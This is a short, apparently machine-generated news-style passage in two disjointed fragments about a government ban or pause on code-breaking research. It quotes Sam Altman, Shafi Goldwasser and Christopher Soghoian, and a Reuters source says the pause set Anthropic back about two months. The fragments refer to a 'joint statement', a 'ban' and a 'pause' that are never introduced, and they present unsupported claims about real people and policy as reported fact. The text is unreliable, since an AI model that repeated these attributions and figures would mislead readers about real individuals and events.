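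OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to make such decisions about code-breaking. The joint statement, however, endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The security expert Christopher Soghoian similarly expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies will do the work instead.

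When the Pentagon stopped funding some basic research after the Mansfield Amendment, researchers could turn to the National Science Foundation. A ban prevents them from doing the work in the United States, regardless of who funds it. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.
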